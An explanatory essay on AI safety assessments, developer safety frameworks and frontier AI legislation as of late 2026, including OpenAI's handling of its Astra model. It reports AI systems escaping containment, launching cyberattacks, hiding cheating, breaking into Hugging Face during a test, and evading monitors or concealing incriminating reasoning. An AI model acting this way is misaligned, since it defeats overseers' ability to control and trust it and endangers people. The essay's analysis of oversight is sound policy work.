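Scientists who want to make recommendations have to do so elsewhere. The Safe AI Forum runs the International Dialogues on AI Safety, private meetings of senior researchers from China and the West that usually end in a public statement. The signatories listed by *International Dialogues on AI Safety* include Bengio, Geoffrey Hinton and Andrew Yao, who have all won the Turing Award, the highest prize in computer science.

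At their first meeting, in England in 2023, the scientists asked developers to spend at least a third of their AI research budgets on safety. In Beijing in March 2024 they proposed red lines for AI systems, such as copying or improving themselves without human approval, or helping to build weapons of mass destruction. Later that year in Venice they called AI safety a "global public good" and asked states to agree on how to respond to an emergency. Noema's *AI Safety Is A Global Public Good* describes this as the most substantive consensus of the first three meetings. The scientists met again in Shanghai in July 2025 and in London in April 2026.

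The dialogues have had modest results. Two months after the Beijing meeting, 16 companies agreed in Seoul to set limits for their own models, which resembles what the scientists had asked for. The scientists may not have caused this, since British and Korean officials had been working on the commitments separately and each company chose its own limits. Governments have still not agreed on common red lines. The dialogues' clearer achievement was getting Chinese and Western scientists to sign the same text when their governments were barely cooperating on the subject.

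The Singapore Consensus is less demanding and has involved more people. Singapore's government organised the first conference in April 2025, two months after the United States and Britain had refused to sign the Paris summit's declaration (Euronews, 2025). A second conference in May 2026 led to a revised list of research priorities by more than 100 contributors from 13 countries, including staff of OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Alibaba, ByteDance and government institutes. Rivals can agree on such a list because much safety research helps everyone and reveals few commercial secrets.

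*The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities*, whose three lead writers include Casper and Mindermann (2026), emphasizes three problems: the growing number of incidents of misuse, open-weight models that are only 3 to 12 months behind the best closed ones, and models that undermine tests or human control. The 2025 version divided research into assessing risks, building safer systems and controlling them after release. The 2026 version adds a fourth area, helping society withstand failures, because prevention has not been enough. It asks funders to support this work and developers to share more information.

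The document commits no one to anything, since the contributors took part as individuals. It also acknowledges that existing methods could have prevented many recent incidents, so developers need stronger incentives to use what researchers have already found. This limits what any research agenda can achieve. The scientists did get a second conference and a report on how companies manage the risks of agents, to which frontier developers contributed information about their own practices. It is much harder to tell whether funders have moved money towards the priorities.

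By autumn 2026, some scientists were no longer willing to rely on voluntary measures. In October, about 400 researchers called for an international body to enforce safety standards, according to Reuters' *Around 400 researchers call for international body to enforce safety standards* (2026). No such body exists yet. The News International's *Geoffrey Hinton, Yoshua Bengio join 400 scientists calling for global AI oversight* (2026) links the call to growing concern about cyberattacks.

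### How assessment goes wrong

An assessment can be out of date within months. For the 2026 edition of their report, Bengio's team used evidence from before December 2025. If the next edition appears in February 2027, the newest of that evidence will be about 14 months old. At the UN panel's rate, the tasks that agents can complete will become four to eleven times longer in that time. According to the 2026 edition, agents could reliably do some programming tasks that take a person half an hour, but they now often finish work that takes a person a day or more.

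The report's treatment of control is also out of date. *Professor Yoshua Bengio's speech at the UN Security Council*, given in September 2026, described agents that had escaped their containment, launched coordinated cyberattacks and altered answers to hide their cheating. This does not contradict the February finding, which concerned systems that nobody could bring back under control. But a minister who had read only the report would have been badly prepared for that summer's incidents.

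The usual remedy is to publish short updates between the main reports. The UN panel can issue thematic briefs whenever it sees a need. The Independent International Scientific Panel on AI's *Preliminary Report* gives May 2027 as the date of the next Global Dialogue, which the panel's next annual report will inform. Updates work well for facts that change quickly, such as what models can do. They matter less for findings that change slowly, such as the weakness of pre-release tests, for which the evidence has only grown stronger. A policy that cites an old figure for a model's ability without giving its date may be relying on outdated evidence.

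Assessors also depend on what developers choose to release. Suppose, as an invented example, that 20 of a developer's 100 safety tests give worrying results, and that it publishes all 80 reassuring results but only 10 of the worrying ones. The share of worrying results then appears to be about 11% instead of 20%, and a panel that summarised the published results perfectly would still underestimate it. Nobody outside the companies can calculate the real figures.

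Access to models matters as much as publication. Researchers can train a small program to detect from a model's internal activity whether the model is being honest, but the UN panel points out that outsiders can check this method on a closed model only if the developer gives them access to its internals. Studying open-weight models partly solves this problem, since the gap in ability is small and many findings should carry over to closed models. But open-weight models reveal little about a developer's unreleased systems or the monitoring around them. Laws that require disclosure would reveal more, and assessors can help by marking which of their conclusions rest on a company's word.

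Politicians can make the same mistake without any assessment at all. In a budget speech in May 2025, Ursula von der Leyen, the president of the European Commission, suggested that AI would approach human reasoning as early as the following year. According to CADE's *Scientists urge European Commission to retract “unscientific” AI claims*, a group of researchers asked her to withdraw the claim because it relied on promotional statements by technology executives. AI's progress since then makes the forecast look much more plausible, but the objection to its source still stands because the Commission had no independent way to tell a good forecast from marketing.

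Frontier developers pay well and own the best models, so researchers who hope to work for one, or who need its grants or computing credits, have a reason to soften their criticism of it. Many leading scientists have had ties to developers. Hinton worked for Google until 2023 and said he left so he could speak freely about the dangers of AI. Ya-Qin Zhang, who takes part in the International Dialogues and helped steer the Singapore Consensus, is a former president of Baidu, a Chinese developer. Excluding everyone with industry ties would remove many of the people who understand the systems best.

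Financial pressure can also push towards alarm. The Future of Life Institute, which campaigns for strict limits on advanced AI, supplied a member of the Singapore steering committee and one of the writing coordinators. Bengio leads LawZero, a non-profit that develops AI meant to be safer. He told the Security Council that it faced an unprecedented threat while he was chairing one assessment and co-chairing the other. A scientist who believes in a danger should probably say so, but a sceptical government can more easily dismiss a neutral summary if its chair is also a prominent campaigner. Both assessments would be more convincing if different people led them, and if every contributor published their funding and previous employers. The UN panel's promise not to take instructions is valuable, but it doesn't cover the subtler influence of jobs its members may hope to get later.

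The deepest disagreement is about how much attention to give to disasters that have not happened. The opening address in Paris treated existential risk as science fiction that delegates could dismiss. Qiao and colleagues take a middle position. They consider misuse, false information and failures in critical systems the most pressing concerns, and they say the conditions that might trigger a catastrophe are not well enough understood. They would still test for dangerous abilities before release wherever the harm might be widespread and hard to reverse. Bengio's team includes loss of control among its main subjects but acknowledges that evidence about future risks often comes from laboratory studies, modelling and theory.

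Part of this disagreement is about values, and more research cannot settle that part. A one-in-a-thousand chance of ten million deaths has the same expected toll as the certain death of ten thousand people. Someone who trusts the estimate will give the two equal priority, but someone who thinks the true chance could as easily be one in a million will deal with the certain deaths first. An assessment can help by stating separately how likely a harm is, how bad it would be and how good the evidence for each estimate is. If it only ranks the risks, readers cannot tell whether a low rank reflects evidence of safety or a lack of evidence.

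According to Brookings, governments were the only group in the consultations before the Global Dialogue to put building countries' capacity first, while most other groups put safety first. That priority is reasonable for a government that lacks the staff to test a model or the money to run one. A report mainly about catastrophic risks could therefore be right about the science and still not address the priorities of many of its readers.

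## Setting limits on acceptable risk

Testers can give a model well-protected software and observe whether it finds unknown flaws. They can't test how much risk of a serious cyberattack the public should bear in return for the model's benefits, because that is a question of values. Two people can agree on every test result and still disagree about releasing the model, because one cares more about losing the benefits or is less willing to take chances with other people's safety. Technical expertise helps a great deal with the factual question of what the model can do, but it gives nobody a special right to decide how much risk is acceptable.

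Developers' documents often fail to separate measuring risk from deciding how much risk is acceptable. Under OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025), the company may release a dangerous model once its safeguards "sufficiently minimize" the risk of severe harm. Testers can measure how often a safeguard fails, but deciding how much failure is acceptable is a value judgement, and so is defining severe harm. OpenAI counts a harm as severe if it kills or seriously injures thousands of people or does hundreds of billions of dollars in economic damage, and it leaves smaller disasters to its other safety measures. Google DeepMind (2025) separates the questions more clearly by including "explicit determinations of risk acceptability" in its risk assessments, though the company still makes those determinations itself.

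### An invented example

Suppose, using invented figures, that a developer can release a model that will earn it $2 billion and bring other people benefits worth $3 billion. The model also has a 1 in 1,000 chance of causing $10 trillion of harm. If that happened, courts could make the developer pay at most $100 billion, because that is all it has.

| | Developer | Society as a whole |
|---|---|---|
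| Benefit of release | $2 billion | $5 billion |
| Loss if the disaster happens | $100 billion | $10 trillion |
| Expected loss at 1 in 1,000 | $0.1 billion | $10 billion |
| Expected result | Gain of $1.9 billion | Loss of $5 billion |
| Break-even probability | 2% | 0.05% |

Release is worthwhile only if the chance of disaster is below the break-even probability, which is the benefit divided by the loss. If the chance is between 0.05% (society's break-even point) and 2% (the developer's), the developer gains from a release that makes society worse off. An honest developer with accurate information could therefore accept forty times as much risk as society should.

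Higher liability would narrow the gap, but the developer would have to be able to pay $4 trillion before its break-even point fell to 0.05%, and hardly any company could. Conscience and reputation, which the table leaves out, would also narrow the gap. The example understates the gap in one respect, because it treats a loss of $10 trillion as only 10,000 times as bad as a loss of $1 billion. A society that might never recover from the larger loss would want a stricter limit than 0.05%.

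### Developers, legislatures or an international agreement

The best argument for leaving the limit to developers is that they understand their models and can react quickly. The changelog in Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) lists five versions of the company's safety framework between February and July 2026, a pace no legislature could match. A developer can also adopt a stricter limit than politicians would support. But a company can loosen its limits as quickly as it can tighten them, and the example shows why it might want to.

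A legislature answers to people who would receive the benefits and suffer the harm, and it already makes similar choices about medicines and dams, but it has less reason to care about foreigners. To extend the invented example, suppose that the developer's home country would get $4 billion of the $5 billion in benefits and suffer a quarter of the harm. At a risk of 1 in 1,000, the country would have an expected gain of $1.5 billion, while the world would have an expected loss of $5 billion. The country's break-even probability is 0.16%, which is far lower than the developer's 2% but still about three times too high.

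An international agreement could take everyone's losses into account and reassure each government that its caution would not hand the market to a foreign rival. But countries differ in how much risk they will accept. A poor country may reasonably accept more in return for faster growth, and a country with a leading developer may accept more because it expects the profits. Negotiations would also be slow and enforcement weak. International limits therefore make most sense for a short list of disasters that would cross borders, with legislatures setting the other limits and developers proposing the tests. At present, developers set most of the limits themselves and propose most of the tests.

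### How a safety framework works

In a safety framework, the developer first identifies a way a model could cause great harm. It then defines a capability threshold, the level of ability at which that harm becomes a real possibility, and tests its models against it. If a model crosses the threshold, the developer must add safeguards, and somebody has to decide whether they are good enough.

OpenAI tracks three kinds of ability: biological and chemical, cybersecurity, and AI self-improvement. To be tracked, a danger must be plausible, measurable, severe, and new compared with what people could do with 2021 tools. It must also be either immediate or impossible to remedy. Each category has a "High" and a "Critical" threshold. A model needs safeguards before release if it reaches "High", and during development as well if it reaches "Critical", even if OpenAI never plans to sell it.

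In cybersecurity, a model is rated High if it removes existing obstacles to large-scale attacks, for instance by automating whole operations against reasonably well-defended targets. It is rated Critical if it can find and exploit previously unknown flaws of every severity in many well-protected critical systems without human help, or if it can devise and carry out a new kind of attack on such targets when given only the goal.

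Testing begins with automated evaluations, for which OpenAI sets warning scores in advance. Testers use a version of the model that rarely refuses and give it the best available tools, because a determined attacker would do the same. They treat the results as a lower bound on what the model can do. The results go to the Safety Advisory Group, a committee of OpenAI staff, which can ask for deeper testing, such as attacks by human experts. A second report lists the ways harm could occur, the safeguard against each, the evidence that the safeguard works and the remaining risk.

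For a model at the Critical level, OpenAI's rule was to "halt further development" until it had specified safeguards that would meet a Critical standard. The 2025 framework did not specify any, but OpenAI expected to update it before any of its models reached that level.

### The cyber threshold in practice

OpenAI's *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) announced on 7 August that the company could not rule out the Critical level for Astra, a model it had not yet released. OpenAI stopped internal work on Astra that did not meet stricter security controls and began to monitor every use of the model as an agent. The company was already worried because other OpenAI agents had broken into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, during a cybersecurity test. After that incident, it had paused some of its most advanced training for two weeks. OpenAI's *Pacing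 model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) added on 18 August that the largest planned training run was still on hold. The new monitoring used roughly a fifth as much computing power as the activity it covered.

OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) gave the formal verdict on 1 September. Astra had a perfect score on a test of exploiting known flaws, but it might have seen some of the answers in its training data. OpenAI therefore built a second test from 20 more recently disclosed, serious flaws in the software that runs code inside Chrome. During this test, Astra found and used two flaws that nobody had reported. In separate work with human experts, it broke out of a well-protected browser and took full control of a well-protected operating system.

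OpenAI had meanwhile strengthened the safeguards. In a test of tricks for getting forbidden hacking help, Astra refused 91.5% of requests, compared with 59% for the previous model. OpenAI also built a test in which a model could try to break into the surrounding systems instead of solving a very hard task. The previous model attempted a break-in in 56% of cases and Astra in none. At first, only a small group of testers would have access to Astra's most advanced hacking abilities. OpenAI concluded that the risk was low enough and released the model two days later.

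The threshold clearly changed what the company did, at considerable cost. It is less clear whether OpenAI kept to its own rule. It continued smaller-scale work, then resumed the large training run on 28 August after introducing new requirements. Someone who takes "halt further development" literally would call this a breach. OpenAI could reply that in early August it had only failed to rule out the Critical level, and that it wrote stricter requirements before restarting its most important work. Nobody outside the company is responsible for deciding which reading is right.

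The judgement that the remaining risk was acceptable is harder still to check. OpenAI's announcements give failure rates for particular safeguards but no estimate of the chance of severe harm. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026), published on the day of release, reports that Astra was better than its predecessor at keeping incriminating statements out of its written reasoning and could sometimes evade the company's monitors when testers told it to try. OpenAI considered this tolerable because Astra was less likely to break safety restrictions. That may be correct, but *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, a critique of the framework's 2025 version, had already objected that it was very unclear how much assurance the safeguards against misuse had to provide.

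### Who decides inside the company

At OpenAI, the chief executive or a designee makes the final decision on release, and the Safety Advisory Group only makes recommendations. The company's leadership appoints the group's members for one-year terms and can make decisions without the group. A board committee oversees the process, and the board can reverse a decision.

At Anthropic, the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer, a designated staff member, decide together whether the company's risk assessment is adequate and whether development or release can go ahead. They then inform the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, whose trustees have no financial stake in the company. If the case for going ahead depends heavily on the argument that rivals' models are already dangerous, the board and the trust must both approve.

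Internal deployment gets less scrutiny, although a developer's own staff often use a model before anyone else and give it access to sensitive systems. OpenAI's framework covers agents for internal use if they substantially advance what AI can do, and it requires safeguards against misbehaviour by a model with High cyber abilities before large-scale internal use. For Astra, OpenAI added an evaluation of the model's behaviour that could block internal use. Anthropic promises to publish an analysis within 30 days of finding that a model it already uses internally poses significantly greater risks of certain kinds than earlier models. The public may learn of such a model only after it has been in use for weeks. Outside experts may advise on a decision at either company, but they cannot block it.

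### The Seoul commitments and what came of them

Anthropic published the first framework in September 2023, and the idea spread through the Frontier AI Safety Commitments, which 16 companies made at the Seoul summit in May 2024. The companies promised to publish frameworks for measuring and managing severe risks. The UK Government's *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024) records that more organisations joined later, bringing the total to 20. Yoshua Bengio welcomed the commitments at the time but told Tech Monitor that regulation would have to accompany them.

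The companies did not agree on a common level of risk. Infosecurity Magazine's *AI Seoul Summit* reported that thresholds were to follow at the next summit, in France, but that summit produced none.

Twelve of the 20 had published a framework by December 2025, according to METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025). METR, a non-profit evaluator, helped invent such frameworks, so it is not a neutral judge of the idea, but its counts are easy to check.

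| Element | Frameworks that include it, out of 12 |
|---|---|
| Safeguards on release and use | 12 |
| Some form of internal or external oversight | 12 |
| Protection of the model's weights against theft | 11 |
| Capability thresholds | 9 |
| Conditions for halting release | 9 |
| Conditions for halting development | 8 |
| Tests designed to bring out a model's full abilities | 7 |

The least burdensome elements are the most common. Even when two companies share an element, they may define it differently. OpenAI's High threshold for biological weapons covers help to someone with a basic relevant technical background, while G42, a company in the United Arab Emirates, monitors for help to someone with only introductory experience of biology. Google DeepMind covers harmful manipulation, which OpenAI and Meta leave out. A model could therefore exceed one company's limits but not another's.

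METR's *Frontier AI Safety Policies* lists the signatories that have no framework for severe risks. They include Mistral in France and three Chinese developers, Zhipu, MiniMax and 01.AI. IBM has only summarised its existing practices, and Samsung's document concerns AI that runs on its devices. None of these companies faced consequences for failing to publish such a framework.

### Commitments that became weaker

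GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0* recounts that Anthropic originally promised to pause development and deployment if it could not put adequate protections in place before its models reached the next level of danger. Anthropic withdrew that promise in February 2026. METR's count of frameworks with conditions for halting development predates this change. Anthropic's current policy separates what the company will do on its own from what it thinks the whole industry should do. Anthropic commits to delay if it has a clear lead in developing a highly capable model, or if it has strong evidence that all its relevant competitors can show that their own models are safe. It also says it would strongly consider pausing in other cases.

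Anthropic's reason is that pausing alone might not make anyone safer. If a careful developer stops while others continue, the least careful developers set the pace, and the careful one loses its influence and its ability to study the best models. Anthropic admits that this situation had not yet arisen. The argument is serious, but it leaves a promise that weakens as competitors become less careful. In return, the company must now publish regular risk reports and acknowledge when the absolute risk is high, even if its own contribution is small. These requirements make a bad decision easier to notice but do little to prevent it.

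Smaller changes have gone in the same direction. Anthropic (2026) says that in 2024 it finished a round of tests three days after its three-month deadline, and it then extended the interval to six months to avoid rushed work. In May 2025 it stopped requiring one of its security standards to protect against sophisticated insiders. The table of thresholds in its current policy covers chemical and biological weapons, sabotage by AI systems and automated research, but not cyberattacks.

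A company that writes its own definition of severe harm can exclude a risk from its framework. OpenAI stopped tracking persuasion in April 2025, saying that it did not fit the definition and needed remedies from society as a whole. It still banned using its products for political manipulation. Shyam Krishna of RAND Europe told Fortune (2025) that OpenAI might now be treating persuasion as a matter for regulation or for its ordinary usage rules. Courtney Radsch of Brookings called the decision an example of the industry's "hubris".

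OpenAI's framework also has a clause about rivals, which lets the company lower its own requirements if another developer releases a High or Critical model without comparable safeguards. OpenAI must first rigorously confirm that this has happened and judge that the change would not meaningfully increase the overall risk. It must also announce the change and stay more protective than the rival. The last condition requires little if the rival has almost no safeguards. OpenAI's announcements about Astra do not rely on the clause.

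Both companies' clauses depend on marginal risk, meaning the risk that one more model adds when dangerous ones already exist. In the invented example, suppose that a rival has already released a similar model and that a second one would raise the chance of disaster from 1 in 1,000 to 1.2 in 1,000. The second release would add $2 billion of expected harm but might add only $1 billion of benefits, because most customers could already use the rival's model. Society would lose, even though the release would look worthwhile if the added harm were compared with the full $5 billion of benefits. A fair comparison has to count only what the release adds, for benefits as well as risk. Anthropic's policy requires a discussion of both, whereas OpenAI's clause mentions only the risk. And if ten developers each added the same 0.2 in 1,000, each could call its own share small while the total risk tripled.

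### Limits from outside the companies

Anthropic proposes that third parties eventually take over part of this work by deciding which developers must argue that their systems are safe, and which arguments are good enough. Governments could appoint these third parties, and until they do, auditors and standards bodies could fill the role voluntarily. California law already requires large developers to publish how they set their thresholds, but lets them choose the thresholds themselves.

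Others want governments to agree on red lines, which prohibit something outright. Computer Weekly's *AI Seoul Summit 16 AI firms make voluntary safety commitments* reported calls for an international agreement on red lines in 2024, two months after the Chinese and Western scientists in Beijing had proposed their list. The Global Call for AI Red Lines, which more than 200 scientists, politicians and other public figures backed at the UN in September 2025, asked governments to reach an agreement by the end of 2026. With less than a month left, they have not done so. In Seoul, countries did at least recognise that an AI system able to evade human oversight could pose severe risks, according to the UK Government (2024).

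A red line is an outright ban, so it is much blunter than a capability threshold. If governments had banned any model that can find and exploit unknown flaws in critical systems, OpenAI could not have released Astra even to the people who defend those systems. A ban on AI systems that copy themselves onto other computers without permission would block far fewer good uses, because hardly anyone needs a system to do that. Red lines are therefore easier to justify for particular actions and uses than for abilities that also have good uses.

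The main objection to any fixed limit is that it is premature. Anthropic says it cannot yet specify in advance which tests will show that a model has crossed a threshold or which protections will be enough, and it found fixed lists of controls too rigid. Its attempt to define the point at which AI dramatically speeds up AI research supports this objection, since it revised the definition in April 2026 and again in July. Under the July version, a model that greatly speeds up research does not cross the threshold if other factors slow progress by as much.

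Governments could set a limit on risk and let developers decide how to show they meet it. Aviation regulators expect manufacturers to show that a catastrophic failure will happen less than about once in a billion flight hours, but let them work out how. Engineers can estimate such rates from the known failure rates of parts, but nobody can yet do the same for a frontier model. Even if testers could safely recreate the conditions for a disaster, they would need about 6,000 independent trials without a failure to be 95% confident that the chance of failure was below 0.05% per trial. For now, a numerical limit could guide judgement but could not settle many cases.

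The Astra case provides a better reply. OpenAI wrote its Critical threshold for cyberattacks 16 months before it had a model that met it, and the wording was still clear enough to use. But OpenAI had not set a standard for safeguards, and had to work one out in a few weeks while a valuable model awaited release. A limit written too early may need correcting, but a developer can write it before knowing how much money it will cost.

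## Turning limits into binding law

A developer can rewrite its own safety framework whenever it likes, unlike a statute. Lawmakers who want lasting limits have to decide whom the law covers, what it requires, who enforces it and what the penalties are. The European Union, China, South Korea and several US states have made quite different choices, while the US Congress is still debating them.

### Whom to cover

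Computing power is a popular test because a developer can calculate it before training starts. A standard approximation is six arithmetic operations per weight per token, where a token is a piece of text about as long as a short word. Training a model with 400 billion weights on 15 trillion tokens would therefore take 6 × (4 × 10¹¹) × (1.5 × 10¹³) = 3.6 × 10²⁵ operations. That is above the EU's threshold of 10²⁵ but below the 10²⁶ that California, New York and South Korea use.

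Computing power measures a model's cost better than its danger, and developers keep finding ways to train equally capable models with less of it. If the computing power needed for a given ability halved every year, a model that takes 10²⁶ operations today would take 1.25 × 10²⁵ in three years and fall below the higher threshold. The EU partly solves this by treating its threshold as a presumption of systemic risk. The European Commission can designate an equally capable model that falls below the threshold, and a developer above it can argue that its model poses no systemic risk.

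The *FRONTIER Act* (2026), a bill that six members of the U.S. House of Representatives introduced in July, handles the problem less well. It would let a new Under Secretary of Commerce for AI Security raise the threshold of 10²⁶ operations but not lower it. Raising it would spare small companies as computing gets cheaper, but only Congress could extend the law to a dangerous model trained with fewer operations than the threshold.

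Many laws add a financial test to exempt small companies. The FRONTIER Act counts spending as well as revenue, because a revenue test alone would miss a young company spending billions of its investors' money before it had much to sell. A "large" developer has had revenue above $50 million and spent at least $1 billion on AI development over the past three years, and a "very large" one has had more than $5 billion in revenue and spent at least $10 billion. But because a company must meet both conditions, one that had spent $5 billion and sold nothing would stay in the lowest tier. It would not have to publish a safety framework or hire an auditor, even though it would also face no pressure from customers.

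Defining covered models by their abilities would come closest to what matters, but a developer may not know whether the law covers a model until after training and testing it, and might then dispute the result. CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework*, a comparison of US state bills with foreign rules, notes that disagreements over such definitions have often held up legislation.

### What to require

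Disclosure is the least demanding requirement. The developer publishes what it tested and what it found, and the law lets it decide what to do about the results. In *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI*, a critique of an OpenAI proposal, Khan (2026) judges that Congress could set up disclosure faster than any other part of a federal law, because companies and states already have templates. Khan also points out that a developer who writes the report and chooses what to black out can withhold almost anything as "trade secrets". A regulator could check the redactions if it received a complete confidential copy.

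A law can go further and require a plan. California's SB 53 makes large developers publish a safety framework and follow it, so a developer that breaks a promise in it violates the law. But a precise promise is easier to break than a vague one, so a cautious company lawyer will recommend vagueness. The FRONTIER Act would counter this by requiring the Under Secretary to issue minimum requirements for frameworks within 180 days. A developer that made a significant change to its framework would have to publish its reasons within 30 days. Such a law would still have let Anthropic withdraw its promise to pause, since it did publish reasons, unless the minimum requirements included a duty to pause.

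The EU requires developers of models with systemic risk to test them, reduce the risks, secure the models and report serious incidents. The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, which the Commission published in July 2025, explains how to do this. Signing it is voluntary, but a company that declines, as Meta did in 2025, has to show in some other way that it complies with the law. Signatories must give the AI Office their safety framework and a report on each new model, and must describe and justify the level of risk they will accept. Even in the strictest Western system, then, the regulator responds to limits that developers propose.

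The FRONTIER Act comes closer to putting a limit into law. It defines acceptable mitigation as enough mitigation to ensure that a model's expected benefits outweigh its catastrophic risk, given the probability and size of both. The model in the earlier break-even example would fail this test. A very large developer would have to hire a private organisation, licensed by the government, to judge whether it meets the standard. Two honest assessors might still disagree about the probability by a factor of ten, and an unfavourable assessment would not automatically stop a release.

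A licence is the most demanding requirement, because the developer must wait for the government's approval. It differs most clearly from a compulsory test or a power to block when the agency is overloaded. Suppose the agency can examine 20 models a year and developers submit 30. Under a licensing law, ten models wait. Under a law that requires a test by a set deadline, ten models go on sale unexamined. If the agency can block models but developers need no permission, all 30 go on sale unless it objects in time. A licence is safest when the agency is weak, but it also holds back useful products the most and gives the government the most power over what companies may build.

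China's system resembles a licence for services offered to the public. A company whose chatbot could influence public opinion must pass a security assessment and register with the authorities before launch. The rules deal largely with what a model may output, including about politics. A licensing authority tests for its government's priorities, which may have little to do with weapons or loss of control.

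### Who enforces, and what disobedience costs

The enforcer can be a specialist agency, a prosecutor or both. The EU relies on the AI Office, part of the Commission, and California on its attorney general. South Korea's science ministry both promotes the AI industry and polices it. The FRONTIER Act would create a similar conflict in the US Commerce Department, which exists largely to promote American business. The Commerce Secretary would appoint the Under Secretary who writes the rules. The bill reduces the risk of weak enforcement by letting state attorneys general sue as well, so states could enforce the law even if the federal government preferred not to.

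A fine can be too small to make a company obey the law. The hypothetical developer described earlier would lose $50 million in sales by testing for another month. If the law required this testing and the company considered only its own finances, a fine would deter it from skipping it when the fine multiplied by the chance of having to pay exceeded $50 million. California's maximum of $1 million for one violation would be too small even if punishment were certain. The FRONTIER Act's $1 million a day would total $30 million over the month, which is also too little. If the company had worldwide turnover of $40 billion, the EU's maximum fine would be $1.2 billion, enough to deter it even if the chance of paying were only 5%.

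Prosecutors may find several violations in one episode, and a company can lose customers and staff if it is publicly found guilty. Even so, the American fines look better suited to minor administrative violations than to decisions worth billions.

| Law | Whom it covers | Main duties | Maximum fine | Position in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | General-purpose models; extra duties for systemic risk, presumed above 10²⁵ operations | Documentation; for systemic risk, also testing, risk reduction, security and incident reports | 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher | Duties since August 2025; AI Office can enforce them since August 2026 |
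| California's SB 53 | Models above 10²⁶ operations; most duties only for developers with revenue above $500 million | Publish and follow a framework; report on new models and incidents; protect whistleblowers | $1 million per violation | In force since January 2026 |
| New York's RAISE Act | Much the same as California | Publish and follow a framework; report incidents | $1 million, then $3 million for repeat violations | Signed in December 2025; applies from January 2027 |
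| China's rules on generative AI | Services offered to the public, whatever their computing power | Security assessment and registration for influential services; control and label content | Set by other laws, such as those on cybersecurity | In force since August 2023; a general AI law is still only planned |
| South Korea's AI Basic Act | Safety duties above 10²⁶ operations; other duties apply more widely | Assess and manage risks; label AI content; large foreign companies appoint a local representative | 30 million won (about $20,000) | In force since January 2026; no fines for at least the first year |

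The enforcement record is short because the laws are new. The AI Office has had its powers for four months, New York has nothing to enforce yet, and South Korea gave companies time to adjust. Illinois has also enacted a frontier law, SB 315. American Enterprise Institute's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026) describes all three state laws as built around transparency, safety frameworks and incident reporting.

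### Who can stop a model

Fines punish a company afterwards, which is of limited use if the harm is irreversible. Few authorities can step in earlier.

| Jurisdiction | Stop training | Stop release | Stop use after release |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU | Nobody under the AI Act | Commission, within the EU market | Commission can order withdrawal or recall |
| California and New York | Nobody under the frontier laws | Nobody under the frontier laws | Nobody under the frontier laws |
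| China | Nobody under the generative AI rules | Cyberspace regulator, for services that must register | Regulators can order a service suspended |
| South Korea | No specific power | Science ministry, if the company is breaking the law | Science ministry, if the company is breaking the law |
| US federal government | No frontier AI statute yet | No frontier AI statute yet | No frontier AI statute yet |

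None of these powers gives regulators much control over what developers do internally. The Chinese rules exempt models that a company does not offer to the public, so a developer could train a dangerous system and use it for its own research without registering it. The EU can remove a model from its market, but the same model can stay on sale elsewhere, and a recall does not affect copies of open weights. South Korea can fine a company that ignores an order to stop, but the fine is less than many engineers earn in a month.

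The FRONTIER Act would go further than any of them. The *Section-by-Section Summary* (Office of Rep. Lori Trahan, 2026) explains that the Commerce Secretary could suspend a model's development, deployment or internal use if it presented an "imminent catastrophic risk". A provisional order would expire after 45 days. A final order would last 90 days, and the Secretary could renew it only after making a new finding. The developer could demand a quick hearing at which the Secretary would have to justify the order, and could then go to the federal courts in Washington. Disobeying an order would cost up to $10 million per violation per day, or $450 million over a full provisional order, and doing so wilfully would be a crime.

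The bill's definition of "imminent" is open to dispute. The bill defines a catastrophic risk as a foreseeable and material risk that a model will contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or to more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident of certain kinds. It defines an imminent catastrophic risk as one that is "present or impending". Read literally, this covers a risk that exists now even if the harm is years away. A Secretary could use that reading against almost any model with dangerous abilities, while a developer would argue that "imminent" must mean more. Congress should settle the meaning itself, because otherwise a judge will first have to decide it during an emergency.

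Defining the government's power in law also protects companies. Under the FRONTIER Act, a federal official could restrict a frontier model on grounds of imminent catastrophic risk only through the Act's own procedure. This limit would not have helped Anthropic in its dispute with the Pentagon, because the Pentagon gave a different reason for its actions.

A rival bill, the AI Kill Switch Act, also from July, would give the power to another department. It would require developers to keep the ability to slow down, suspend or shut down their models. *House lawmakers introduce bipartisan AI 'kill switch' bill following OpenAI cyber incident* (Office of Rep. Ted Lieu, 2026) says that the Homeland Security Department could order emergency action after consulting the Commerce Secretary and the director of national intelligence. Congress could not pass both bills unchanged, because the FRONTIER Act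 would leave Homeland Security no such role. But either bill could require developers to keep the ability to shut down their models, since an order to suspend a model achieves little if the developer cannot carry it out.

### The American dispute over levels of government

The main American argument is about which level of government should make the rules. In early June 2026, President Trump signed an executive order setting up voluntary federal reviews of new frontier models. Days later, Representatives Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, released a draft of the Great American AI Act. According to Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026), the draft would have required developers with annual revenue above $500 million to publish safety frameworks and made them liable for up to $1 million a day for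 violations. In return, it would have overridden state laws "specifically regulating the development" of AI models for three years.

States could still have regulated how people use AI. But the draft would have removed part of a California law on watermarking and all of another that makes developers publish summaries of their training data. Trahan's office said the bill would "federalize" the frontier laws of California, New York and Illinois, and that state attorneys general could enforce the federal version.

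Safety groups objected at once. Brad Carson, a former Democratic congressman who leads Americans for Responsible Innovation, called preemption a "generational mistake" that would turn the present minimum into a maximum. The Washington Examiner's *The pitfalls facing the bipartisan AI regulation bill* reports opposition from industry and labour groups too. Bullock (2026), in *Congress Should Do Something*, considered the draft the best federal framework for frontier safety so far, but thought its sweeping preemption would make it do more harm than good unless Congress changed it.

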